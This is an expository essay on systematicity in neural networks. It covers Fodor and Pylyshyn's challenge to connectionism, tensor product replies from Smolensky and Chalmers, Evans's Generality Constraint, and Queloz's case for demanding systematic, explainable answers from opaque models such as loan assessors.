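# Systematicity in neural networks: what it means, whether opaque models have it, and how much of it to demand

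## Neural networks, opacity and the meanings of "systematic"

Philosophers and cognitive scientists call thought systematic in two main senses. In recent cognitive science, it means that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The older sense goes back to eighteenth-century philosophers such as Christian Wolff and Immanuel Kant. For them, a body of claims is systematic if the claims are consistent, support one another and follow from few principles, as in Euclid's geometry, the classic model.

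Both uses now appear in discussions of artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that networks do not explain why a thinker who has one capacity also has related ones. Queloz (2025) returned to the older use in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, arguing that people who rely on opaque models often have good reason to want systematic answers from them.

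### What a neural network is

A neural network consists of simple units with connections between them. Every connection has a number, its weight. A unit takes the numbers that reach it, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. With incoming numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the activation is

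$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b),$$

where $b$ is a constant belonging to the unit and $f$ is often the function that leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero.

A lender might use a network to assess loan applications. One of its units might receive the applicant's income in tens of thousands of euros, with weight 0.4, and the number of missed payments, with weight −0.9. If $b$ is zero, an income of €30,000 and two missed payments give 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6, so the activation is zero. With no missed payments, it would be 1.2. One unit is easy to follow, but networks stack units in layers, each working on the activations of the layer before, and large networks have many billions of weights. Designers do not choose what the middle layers respond to. In an image network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early layers might come to detect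 edges, and deeper layers might come to detect faces.

Nobody types the weights in. Training usually starts from random weights and a stock of examples with known right answers. The training program runs an example through the network and measures the error as a single number, the loss $L$. It then works out, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

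$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. After a great many such steps the network does well on its examples, and whatever it has learned from them lies in the weights.

A language model is a network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further on example answers and human ratings.

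Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Older "recurrent" networks read a text word by word and had to squeeze everything so far into one list of numbers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for every token, and information can pass directly from one position to another through a mechanism with the name attention. From the vector at each position the network computes three more. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, explain them roughly like this: the query encodes what information would be useful at that position (which noun goes with this verb, say), the key encodes what information a position has to offer, and the value is the content that moves if query and key match. With the queries, keys and values of all positions collected in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

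$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^T$ scores every query against every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a manageable range, and the softmax turns each row of scores into shares that add up to one. Each position then receives an average of the values, weighted by its row of shares. Designers fix these operations, but training determines what the queries and keys respond to.

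### Programs that work on symbols

For much of the twentieth century, the leading approach in artificial intelligence and cognitive science was to try to explain thinking as computation over structured symbols, like that of an ordinary rule-based program (Millière, 2024, *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*). A symbolic program stores expressions that have parts and applies rules that refer to those parts. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) traces the first commercially viable AI, the expert systems, to this approach. An expert system for loans might contain the rule "if the applicant has missed more than three payments, refuse", and the list of rules it applied to a case is already a kind of explanation.

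For language, Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example of a grammar in which a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and "loves" is a transitive verb. This grammar cannot include "John loves the girl" without also including "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". A standard neural network has no such rule at the start, so if it treats the four sentences alike, it does so because of the weights produced by training.

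Neural networks and symbolic programs differ in what their designers build in. A network can in principle carry out any computation that a symbolic program can, so calling a system a network doesn't rule out that it uses symbols internally.

### Two kinds of opacity

People call neural networks opaque even though at least their developers can inspect the weights, just as a reader can inspect the rules of a small expert system. Queloz distinguishes mechanistic opacity, the difficulty of following how a network computes its output, from rational opacity, the difficulty of seeing what supports the output and why one should accept it.

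Suppose the lender's network recommends refusing a loan. The network is mechanistically opaque in that an engineer can print out every weight and repeat the calculation step by step, and still be unable to say which features of the application mattered or how they combined. The applicant has a different problem, which is that the word "refused" doesn't show the reasons for the refusal or whether it is a mistake.

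The second problem has reached the courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit standing too weak. The Court held that the customer must be able to learn which personal data went into the decision and how they were used, through a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied". It added that saying how far different data would have changed the result might help, but that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The ruling covers automated decisions whether or not a neural network makes them, and even a short, perfectly traceable formula could fail the Court's test if the customer could not understand it.

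So a system can be mechanistically clear and rationally opaque. Conversely, a lender might give sound reasons for a refusal even though nobody can trace how the network reached its recommendation. The Court's word "actually" matters here because the reasons that would justify a refusal may not be the ones that produced it, and an applicant who wants to challenge the decision needs to know the reasons that produced it.

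Opacity also depends on the person trying to understand the system. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) adopts a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant to understanding it. Developers typically know the learned weights, but many other people need a different kind of fact to understand the system.

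### Four senses of "the systematicity of thought"

On Queloz's account, the applicant wants to see how the refusal fits with the data, the lender's principles and the treatment of similar applicants. This is a demand for systematicity in the older sense. To separate that sense from the one Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, Queloz distinguishes four senses of "the systematicity of thought".

| Sense | Example |
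|---|---|
| A pattern in thinkers' capacities | Whoever can think that humans walk dogs can also think that dogs walk humans, though few believe it. |
| The inner structure of what someone thinks (microsystematicity) | The thought that John is happy has one part in common with the thought that Harry is happy, and another with the thought that John is tired. |
| The order of a whole set of thoughts (macrosystematicity) | A lender's decisions over a year all follow from three published rules, and no two of them conflict. |
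| An ideal that guides thinking | A stick looks straight in the air and bent in the water. Someone notices the conflict and looks for an account that removes it. |

The pattern in capacities is an empirical matter. Fodor granted that a mind could be able to grasp that Mary loves John but unable to grasp that John loves Mary, though he thought no such minds exist. Microsystematicity concerns the contents of thoughts rather than anyone's abilities, and Queloz treats it as all or nothing because a thought either has recombinable parts or does not. Macrosystematicity comes in degrees, since a set of claims can be more or less consistent, coherent, comprehensive, principled and parsimonious.

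Systematicity is what Kant called a regulative ideal, one that guides thinking even though nobody fully attains it. In Queloz's sense, a model "strives" for systematicity if it is reliably disposed to produce orderly output and to correct departures from order, even if it doesn't want anything and isn't conscious.

### Parts, wholes and new cases

Several related terms are easy to confuse with systematicity. One is compositionality, a principle about meaning. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes as its reference point, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the whole means. Replacing "Caesar" with "Cicero" in "Caesar conquered Gaul" alters the meaning by changing a part, while swapping "Caesar" and "Gaul" alters it by changing the arrangement. Russin and colleagues point out that the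 principle can be read as a claim about the language or as a hypothesis that speakers work out the meaning of a sentence by assembling the meanings of its words. A language could satisfy the principle even if some of its speakers understood sentences in another way.

Productivity is the capacity to handle unboundedly many expressions, including longer ones than the learner has met. English speakers easily understand "here is the clerk who lost the form that came from the bank that refused the loan", and could follow another clause or two. The claim that this capacity has no limit is an idealisation, since human memory and lifespans are finite. Systematicity does not need this idealisation. A language with only a hundred sentences leaves no room for productivity, but its speakers' ability to understand some sentences may still be tied to their ability to understand related ones.

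Systematic generalisation means that a learner performs correctly on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who has come across "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" generalises systematically if they then understand "the dog is awake".

"New" is ambiguous here, but machine learning has more precise terms. Test data are in-distribution if they are like the training examples and out-of-distribution if they are not. Formally, they are out-of-distribution when $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the inputs and $Y$ the right answers. But as *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the label does not specify what has changed. For example, a loan model trained on salaried applicants may be used on self-employed ones, or on the same sort of applicants in a recession.

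The term "out-of-distribution" is informative only if one adds in what respect the input is new. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses strings of letters as an example. If a model has trained on the string APPL, the same string again is in-distribution. PALP has the same letters in a new order, which the paper labels compositional. APPY contains a new letter, and the paper calls only this case out-of-distribution. By the general definition, PALP would qualify too if the training strings never had that order. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, lists six types of generalisation, including generalisation to new combinations, tasks, languages and subject domains. A test can be unfamiliar in one of these respects and familiar in the rest. Large language models have also trained on so much text that, as *At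 the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes, it is hard to say what truly lies outside it.

### How the senses come apart

A model can be systematic in its capacities, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, and still make inconsistent claims. Suppose a model can handle every recombination of the words it knows, including both "the bank may refuse the customer" and "the customer may refuse the bank". A user asks whether lenders should take an applicant's postcode into account, and the model answers with a firm no and gives reasons. When the user asks again in a new conversation, with slightly different wording, it answers with a firm yes and gives reasons for that too. This is possible because a system that can formulate a claim can also formulate its denial, and being able to form both does not settle which to assert.

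A toy language that Russin and colleagues take from the philosopher Gareth Evans can illustrate the opposite case. It has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on), which make a hundred sentences (Fa, Fb, Ga and so on). We can give the sentences' meanings either by defining each of the twenty words and adding a rule for combining them, or by writing a separate entry for each of the hundred sentences. Suppose a program stores the hundred entries under arbitrary code numbers, with the true ones marked, and prints the true ones on request. If whoever compiled the table was careful, the output will never contain a contradiction.

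Yet the program treats each entry as a whole, without parts, so deleting the entry for Fa leaves the other ninety-nine unchanged. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate this with a phrase book, from which a traveller could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Evans proposed a test to identify a speaker who has only memorised sentences, which is to introduce a new name in one sentence, Fz, and see whether the speaker now understands Gz and Hz. Someone who knows the words and the rule will understand both, whereas the table has no entry for either.

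The sentences in the table have visible parts, such as the F and the a, but only the reader makes use of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn are explicit that a thought can be complex in content without the representation that carries it being complex, and the table is an extreme instance. It also shows that systematic behaviour is not enough to establish systematic representation. Within the hundred sentences, the table gives exactly the answers a rule would give, so its behaviour can look systematic (behavioural systematicity) even though the states that produce it lack the reusable parts needed for representational systematicity. The table also has little macrosystematicity beyond its consistency, since its hundred facts are unconnected and need not follow from any principle. If someone entered a contradiction, the program would not detect it.

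"Are neural networks systematic?" is thus several questions, which may have different answers and may matter for different reasons. An engineer who must predict how the lender's model will treat an unusual application cares whether the model works with reusable parts. Knowing that would be of little help to a rejected applicant, who wants to know whether the rejection follows from principles the lender applies to everybody. Which of these kinds of systematicity do opaque models lack, and which should people want from them?

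## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks do not explain systematic thought

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks, which had quickly gained followers in psychology and philosophy. The networks of the time were tiny by present standards, but greater size does not by itself answer the argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn were mainly asking what kind of theory could explain why a thinker who has one capacity also has related ones, rather than how well networks perform.

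### The argument step by step

1. The capacity to think one thought comes with the capacity to think its structural variants. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbol systems explain it. In a symbol system, the representation of "John loves the girl" contains representations of John, of loving and of the girl. The same parts in another order represent "the girl loves John".
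4. Networks as such do not explain it, because a network's representations need not have parts of this kind.
5. So connectionists either leave systematicity unexplained or build a network that runs a symbol system. If they do the latter, it is the symbol system that explains systematicity, and the network only shows how a brain might run one.

*Systematicity redux*, a later restatement of the argument, concludes that connectionism either fails as a theory of the mind's basic design or is no alternative to the language of thought. The language of thought is the hypothesis that thinking consists of operations on inner symbols with a grammar.

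Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the contrast between symbol systems and networks with two small machines. One reads expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form P&Q, it writes P. The other is a network in which activity in a node labeled "A&B" causes activity in a node labeled "A". Both get from "A and B" to "A". On the tape, the symbol A is literally part of the symbol A&B, and the rule applies to every expression of that form, however long. In the network, the "&" occurs only in the label, and renaming the nodes would not change how the network runs. To get from C&D to C, the network needs another link. A designer using such links could just as easily build a mind that draws these conclusions from premises with three parts but not from premises with two.

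The shared parts must also mean roughly the same thing wherever they occur. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" does little to help someone understand "the man kicked the bucket" if it means that he died. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this requirement the principle of compositionality, and argue that a language can be systematic only to the extent that it satisfies the principle.

### Why a complete list explains nothing

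*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) uses a miniature language to explain what the argument demands. Every speaker has exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, which we might read as "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Ann" and "Bill sees Bill". A lookup table with four rows reproduces everything these speakers can do, and Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that the table is probably the most efficient way to build a speaker of such a small language.

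But four possible rows allow fifteen different tables with at least one sentence, and the table theory gives no reason to expect the full one. Suppose instead that the speakers know names and a relation, and have a rule that puts a name on each side of the relation. A speaker who knows both names has all four sentences, one who knows only "a" has just aRa, and one who knows only "b" has just bRb. The rule excludes the other twelve sets of sentences. If every speaker who knows both names has all four sentences, the rule explains why, whereas on the table theory it is a coincidence.

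So showing that a network behaves systematically does not meet the challenge. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can in principle do whatever a symbolic program does. They also consider a connectionist whose policy is to build only networks in which every aRb node comes with a bRa node. They reply that this policy describes the regularity, but a theory of the mind must name a mechanism that produces it in nature. Goodale and Mascarenhas make the same complaint about a recent claim that meta-learning, a training method, has answered the argument.

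The argument has some implications for behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn write that if representations have no parts, gaps in a mind's abilities should be normal. A network that showed no gaps would therefore need explaining, but it would not refute them, because they could say that it had come to implement a symbol system.

### How systematic is thought?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence that capacities come in families is the absence of exceptions among native speakers. They extend the claim to animals, arguing that if animal minds were unsystematic, there should be animals that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but can never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They are "prepared to bet" that such animals are rare. When an animal does respond to a stimulus, such as a predator's shape, as an unanalysed whole, they expect a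 special ecological reason.

Other philosophers doubted that the pattern is so regular. In 2004, Kent Johnson attacked the conception of systematicity behind the argument. One difficulty is deciding which variants belong to a family. English speakers say "Ann ate" and "Ann ate the cake", but they say "Ann dined" and not "Ann dined the cake", and "devoured" normally needs an object. If any verb may replace any other, the claim that all the variants are English sentences is false. If words count as the same kind only when they can replace each other in every sentence, the claim is true by definition and needs no explanation. A defender of the argument needs categories that linguists can identify on other grounds, such as "noun phrase" and "transitive verb", and must accept that the resulting families have some exceptions.

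A Fodorian can add that people can think things English grammar doesn't let them say, since anyone can work out what "Ann dined the cake" would mean. Hadley (1996) makes a related point in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*. It is far from clear that someone who can believe that Kim sees a tree can also believe that a tree sees Kim. But they can understand "a tree sees Kim" well enough to know that it describes something impossible, and can even imagine a cartoon of it. Hadley therefore restricts the claim to thinking and understanding.

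A different doubt comes from evidence, cited by Hadley, that children do not show strong forms of systematicity in the earliest stages of learning a language. Hadley grades learners by the novelty of the sentences they can interpret. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that children never go through a stage in which noun phrases have one internal structure before the verb and another after it. The two findings are compatible, because a child may give "the big dog" the same structure before and after the verb and still be slow to use a newly learned verb in new sentences.

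Fodor and Pylyshyn also claim that inference is systematic, so a mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer P from "P and Q". That is plausible for such immediate steps. Hadley finds it unclear whether they would extend the claim to inferring "if not Q then not P" from "if P then Q", and reports that other critics questioned whether human inference is systematic at all. So the ability to make one inference may bring fewer others with it than a logic textbook would suggest.

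Even if the families have exceptions, what people can understand is far too patterned to be a coincidence, so it still needs an explanation. But the exceptions affect which explanation is best. If systematicity is partial and grows with learning, a theory that guarantees it from the start predicts more of it than people have, and a theory that describes how it develops has an advantage.

### Can symbol systems be unsystematic too?

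Two years later, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin made the demand stricter in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted 1991). They held that it is a law of nature that cognitive capacities are systematic, and that connectionists had to explain how this could be so. Exhibiting a systematic network would not be enough. They argued that symbol systems meet this demand because such a system cannot produce the representation aRb without producing its constituents a, R and b, so whatever meets the conditions for representing aRb also meets those for representing bRa.

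Hadley denies that this follows, because a system with all three parts also needs procedures that can assemble them into bRa. Suppose the miniature language allows only "a" before R but either name after it. The system then has aRa and aRb, which both contain real constituents, but not bRa. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa similarly argued in a 2003 book that neither symbol systems nor networks produce systematicity without further assumptions. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, whom Hadley quotes, went further and said that classical theorists, who support the symbolic approach, get systematicity by assuming it.

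Hadley thinks this last charge is unfair. Classical theorists constantly refer to procedures that respond to the structure of symbols, and artificial intelligence research on language has produced many programs that take sentences apart and put new ones together. Classical theorists therefore have the outline of an explanation, even if the details are missing. But he argues that if they may assume suitable procedures, connectionists may assume suitable connections and weights.

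The classical reply is that one of the two assumptions needs more justification than the other. A symbol system is systematic "by default", as Goodale and Mascarenhas put it, whereas a network is not. The rule with the gap is longer than the rule without it, because it has to divide the names into classes and specify which class may go where, and a theorist who proposes it must justify the extra clause. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already written that a theory with shared parts and shared rules would "have to go out of its way" to accommodate a speaker who has only one of the two sentences.

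English has rules of the supposedly contrived kind. "He" goes before the verb and "him" after it, so "he loves Mary" is correct and "Mary loves he" is not. English is still systematic here because the pronouns come in pairs, which lets speakers express the reversed thought as "Mary loves him". The bare idea of a symbol system does not guarantee such pairs. Because they were dissatisfied with the argument from defaults, the cognitive scientists Steven Phillips and William Wilson looked for a stricter version of the symbolic view in category theory, the mathematical theory of structure. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that Phillips and Wilson wanted to identify exactly those symbolic theories that have to be systematic.

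The appeal to defaults supports only the modest conclusion that symbol systems need fewer extra assumptions to explain systematicity, not that they make it a law. Queloz also notes that explaining systematicity as a matter of law is a very strong requirement, which symbol systems probably cannot meet either. If the requirement is relaxed to allow plausible added assumptions, a network with the right added structure could also explain systematicity, and the question becomes how natural that structure is.

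### Does the argument prove too much?

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with networks in which a single node stands for each concept, show that such nodes have no meaningful parts, and then say that nothing changes if a pattern of activity over many units replaces the node. These two cases cover every possible network, so if the argument were sound, no network could have representations whose meaning depends on their parts. But everyone agrees that networks that implement symbol systems do have such representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn exempt these networks in their conclusion, and Chalmers finds no step in their argument that justifies the exemption.

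Chalmers compares this to a scientist who claims to have proved that the chemistry of life could not have arisen on any planet. When someone points out that there is life on Earth, she replies that she has therefore shown there is no life anywhere else. But her proof did not depend on anything special about Earth, so its failure for Earth is a reason to doubt it for every other planet too.

Chalmers also considers another reading of the argument, on which no system can combine meanings systematically unless its complex representations literally contain their parts. Networks that implement symbol systems meet this condition, so the argument does not apply to them. Chalmers objects that this premise begs the question, because connectionists dispute that literal containment is necessary. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that the original argument fails, but defends its conclusion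 against the networks that critics had offered as counterexamples.

Chalmers argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn go wrong when they extend their argument from single nodes to patterns of activity. If each concept has its own fixed node, which can only be on or off, a network switches on the same nodes for "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John". If a concept is represented by a pattern of activity, the pattern can vary with the concept's place in the sentence. This makes structured representation possible, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that it does not ensure it. Structured representation also requires a method that uses the variation in the right way.

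### Binding words to roles

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered one obvious way for a network to represent who loves whom, with separate features for John as the one who loves and John as the one who is loved. The features John-agent, loves and Mary-patient would then represent "John loves Mary". This works for one sentence at a time. But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" switches on John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient, and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switches on the same six. More specific features, such as agent-of-loving-Mary, would distinguish the two sentences, but a language would need about as many of these features as it has sentences. And if John-agent and John-patient are unrelated features, nothing explains why anyone who has one also has the other.

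Smolensky responded by computing the representation of John-as-agent from separate vectors for John and for the role. The idea first appeared in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* and was developed fully in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990).

Let the vector for John be (1, 0) and the vector for Mary (0, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences and can be left aside. A network that simply adds up the people in the sentence gets

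$$(1,0) + (0,1) = (1,1),$$

whoever loves whom. Now give the roles vectors as well, say (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the beloved. To bind a person to a role, multiply each number in the person's vector by each number in the role's vector and arrange the products in a grid, with the person's numbers going down and the role's going across. This grid is the tensor product of the two vectors. The representation of the sentence is the sum of its bindings. For "John loves Mary" we get

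$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and for "Mary loves John"

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two sentences now have different representations, and each person is recoverable. To find out who the lover is, multiply the grid by the vector for the lover role:

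$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The answer is John in the first case and Mary in the second. Multiplying by (0, 1) gives the beloved.

With these simple vectors, the top left cell of the grid is still just a John-as-lover unit. That changes if the role vectors are spread out. Let the lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the beloved (0.8, −0.6). The grids become

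$$\text{John loves Mary: }\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Mary loves John: }\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four units are active in both cases, and none of them stands for John as lover. Even so, multiplying the first grid by (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.36 + 0.64, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0), which is the vector for John. If the vectors for the people were spread out too, no unit would have a fixed assignment to a person.

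Exact recovery requires that no role vector be a weighted sum of the others. If both roles had the vector (1, 0), the two sentences would again have the same grid. Vectors with two numbers can keep only two roles fully separate. A network with too few units for the structure it has to hold loses accuracy gradually. A grid can also fill a role in a larger structure, as in "Ann thinks that John loves Mary", but each level of embedding multiplies the number of units by the length of the role vectors.

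If such a network can represent one sentence, it can also represent the other, since both use the same four vectors and the same multiplication. So Smolensky has provided a mechanism, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked.

### Fodor and McLaughlin's reply

Fodor and McLaughlin had two objections. One is that networks do not have to use tensor products, so the architecture permits systematicity without requiring it. Smolensky can wire a network so that it can represent aRb exactly when it can represent bRa, but he could equally well wire it so that it can represent aRb exactly when it can represent some unrelated zSq.

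Chalmers replies that this complaint rests on the wrong alternatives. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody thinks that this makes human systematicity an accident. The relevant question is whether a system that starts from a normal initial state and develops in a normal environment will end up systematic. To explain systematicity fully, connectionists would have to identify a property that makes networks systematic and then show that development reliably produces it. Chalmers admits that they had identified only the property. This left a gap in their theory, but classical theorists also need to explain how brains come to have the procedures that recombine symbols.

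Fodor and McLaughlin also object that the constituents of a representation like the spread-out grid above are "imaginary" and cannot cause anything. When a symbol system represents "John loves Mary", a symbol for John is physically present and can affect what happens next. In the grid, the vector (1, 0) is not present until someone multiplies it out.

Chalmers tested this claim. He used 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their passive counterparts, with five possible words for each position. An encoder network learned to compress each sentence into thirteen numbers from which it could reconstruct the original. A second network then learned to turn the thirteen numbers for an active sentence into those for its passive, without decoding the sentence in between. It trained on 75 pairs. When Chalmers gave it the other 50 active sentences, its output decoded to the correct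 passive every time, and the reverse transformation worked equally well. A network that had only memorised the 75 pairs should have done no better than chance on the rest.

So structure can guide a computation even if the parts never appear separately. The test was narrow, however, because the encoder had trained on all 250 sentences and only the transformation was new. Chalmers also grants that people can learn the passive without meeting more than half of the possible sentences. Hadley gives a more general reason to doubt that constituents need symbols of their own to affect processing. They determine the mathematical properties of the whole vector. In the spread-out grids, swapping John and Mary changes all four numbers, and the network's next step depends on those numbers.

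### A rival theory or an implementation?

On the other side of the dilemma, a classical theorist can accept everything that tensor products do and reply that Smolensky has only explained how to run a symbol system on a network. Smolensky disagrees. He thinks symbolic descriptions of what a network represents are often useful and should be taken seriously, but that the network processes the whole vector at once, balancing many soft constraints, rather than applying symbolic rules one after another. He argues that a network that only implemented a symbol system would be as brittle as the original. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reject the dilemma for a different reason, arguing that structured representation cannot be what divides the two camps because connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure in networks.

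Neither side persuaded the other. *On being systematically connectionist* lists networks that connectionists had proposed and reports that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that any of them explained systematicity without symbols. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) was still arguing that Smolensky's solution did not work.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a symbol system. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn set a strict standard, requiring that the parts of a complex symbol correspond to real physical parts of the brain's state and that these physical parts cause the behaviour. By that standard, a tensor product network is a rival to symbol systems, because its grids do not contain their constituents as separate pieces. A looser standard requires only reusable, recoverable constituents on which the processing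 depends. The same network would meet it and count as an unusual kind of symbol system. Classical theorists can then claim the network's successes as their own, but the more kinds of mechanism they count as symbolic, the less they say about how the mind works and the weaker their objection to connectionism becomes.

Chalmers argues that connectionists could adopt the classical account of how meanings combine and still have a different theory of perception, memory, categorisation and motor control. He imagines two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, who tell the first cognitive psychologists that they must either ignore conditioning or admit that they are merely implementing behaviourism. This is a false choice because there is more to the mind than conditioning, and Chalmers applies the same reasoning to the classical account.

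### From systematic thinking to a language of thought

The argument also has a positive conclusion, that people think in an inner language. Queloz objects that the phrase "systematicity of thought" hides two steps towards this conclusion. Fodor first explains the pattern in thinkers' capacities by microsystematicity, the inner structure of what they think, and few philosophers object to that. He then adds a private system of symbols in each thinker's head, with a matching structure. This is a further claim, because by Fodor and Pylyshyn's own account a thought with complex content need not have a complex representation. They support the claim by arguing that shared inner parts would explain the pattern and that there seems to be no other explanation.

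Gareth Evans accepted that thoughts have structure but did not infer from this that there are inner symbols. He pictured the thought that a is F as the point where two series of thoughts cross. One series keeps a and varies what is said of it (a is F, a is G, a is H), and the other keeps F and varies the subject (a is F, b is F, c is F). From this he derived his Generality Constraint. If someone can think that a is F, they must have the conceptual resources to think that a is G, for every property G of which they have a conception. According to Evans, the thoughts that John is happy and that Harry is happy are alike in that the thinker exercises the same ability in both, which we call having the concept of happiness. This ability includes being able to tell happy people from unhappy ones and knowing what follows from someone's being happy.

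Fodor's regularity is an empirical claim, whereas Evans's Generality Constraint is a condition on crediting anyone with a thought. Suppose an animal reacted to a over b but could never learn to react to b over a. If the animal has the thought that a is over b, Fodor would have to count it as an exception to his regularity. Evans could say that it does not have that thought. If Evans is right, some of the pattern that Fodor wants to explain comes from the standards by which we attribute thoughts. How human beings meet those standards would still be an empirical question.

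Queloz suggests that people come to think systematically by learning. They may acquire techniques of thinking from those around them, above all by learning to talk, and the systematic patterns may emerge as they form and exercise these abilities together. Perhaps, then, thought does not start out with a structure that language expresses. Queloz adds that inferring the structure of a cause from the structure of its effect is risky in any case.

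A Fodorian has two answers to the claim that language creates this structure. The first is that creatures without language should then lack it, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn conjectured that animals' capacities are systematic too. This answer depends on their conjecture being right. The second answer is stronger. Abilities have a basis in the brain, so we can ask what happens there when someone thinks that John is happy and then that Harry is happy. If the two events have nothing in common, it is puzzling that someone who learns more about happiness immediately applies it to both men. But if the same state plays the same role in both events, combining with a state for John in one and a state for Harry in the other, then the brain's computation depends on reusable parts. These parts are very close to what Fodor meant by symbols.

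A defender of Evans can accept that there is a reusable state and still deny that it belongs to a language. In the spread-out grids, "John" contributes the same vector to both sentences, and a fixed operation combines that vector with roles, but the grids do not contain separate symbols in a row. The Fodorian answer is therefore a good argument for representational systematicity, but a weaker one for the literal inner sentences that Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed in 1988.

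Fodor also concluded that a concept gets its content from its relation to things in the world, independently of any other concept, and that the meanings of complex thoughts are built up from these independent pieces. This would be a problem for connectionists, because what a pattern of activity means in a network depends on its relations to many other patterns. Queloz replies that, as the philosopher Robert Brandom points out, building complex thoughts out of simpler ones by rules that can be applied repeatedly is different from being able to compute the meaning of the result from the parts in isolation.

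Suppose that what a claim means depends on which other claims it rules out. Neither "every key in the drawer is brass" nor "the spare key is in the drawer" rules out "the spare key is steel", but the two together do. Finding out what the conjunction excludes therefore takes more than merging the lists of what each half excludes. It requires considering how the halves bear on each other and on further claims. Yet the rule for joining claims with "and" works the same way every time, and its results can be used in longer claims. Systematicity and productivity need repeatable rules of this kind, and Brandom argues that such rules do not require each claim to have a meaning independent of other claims.

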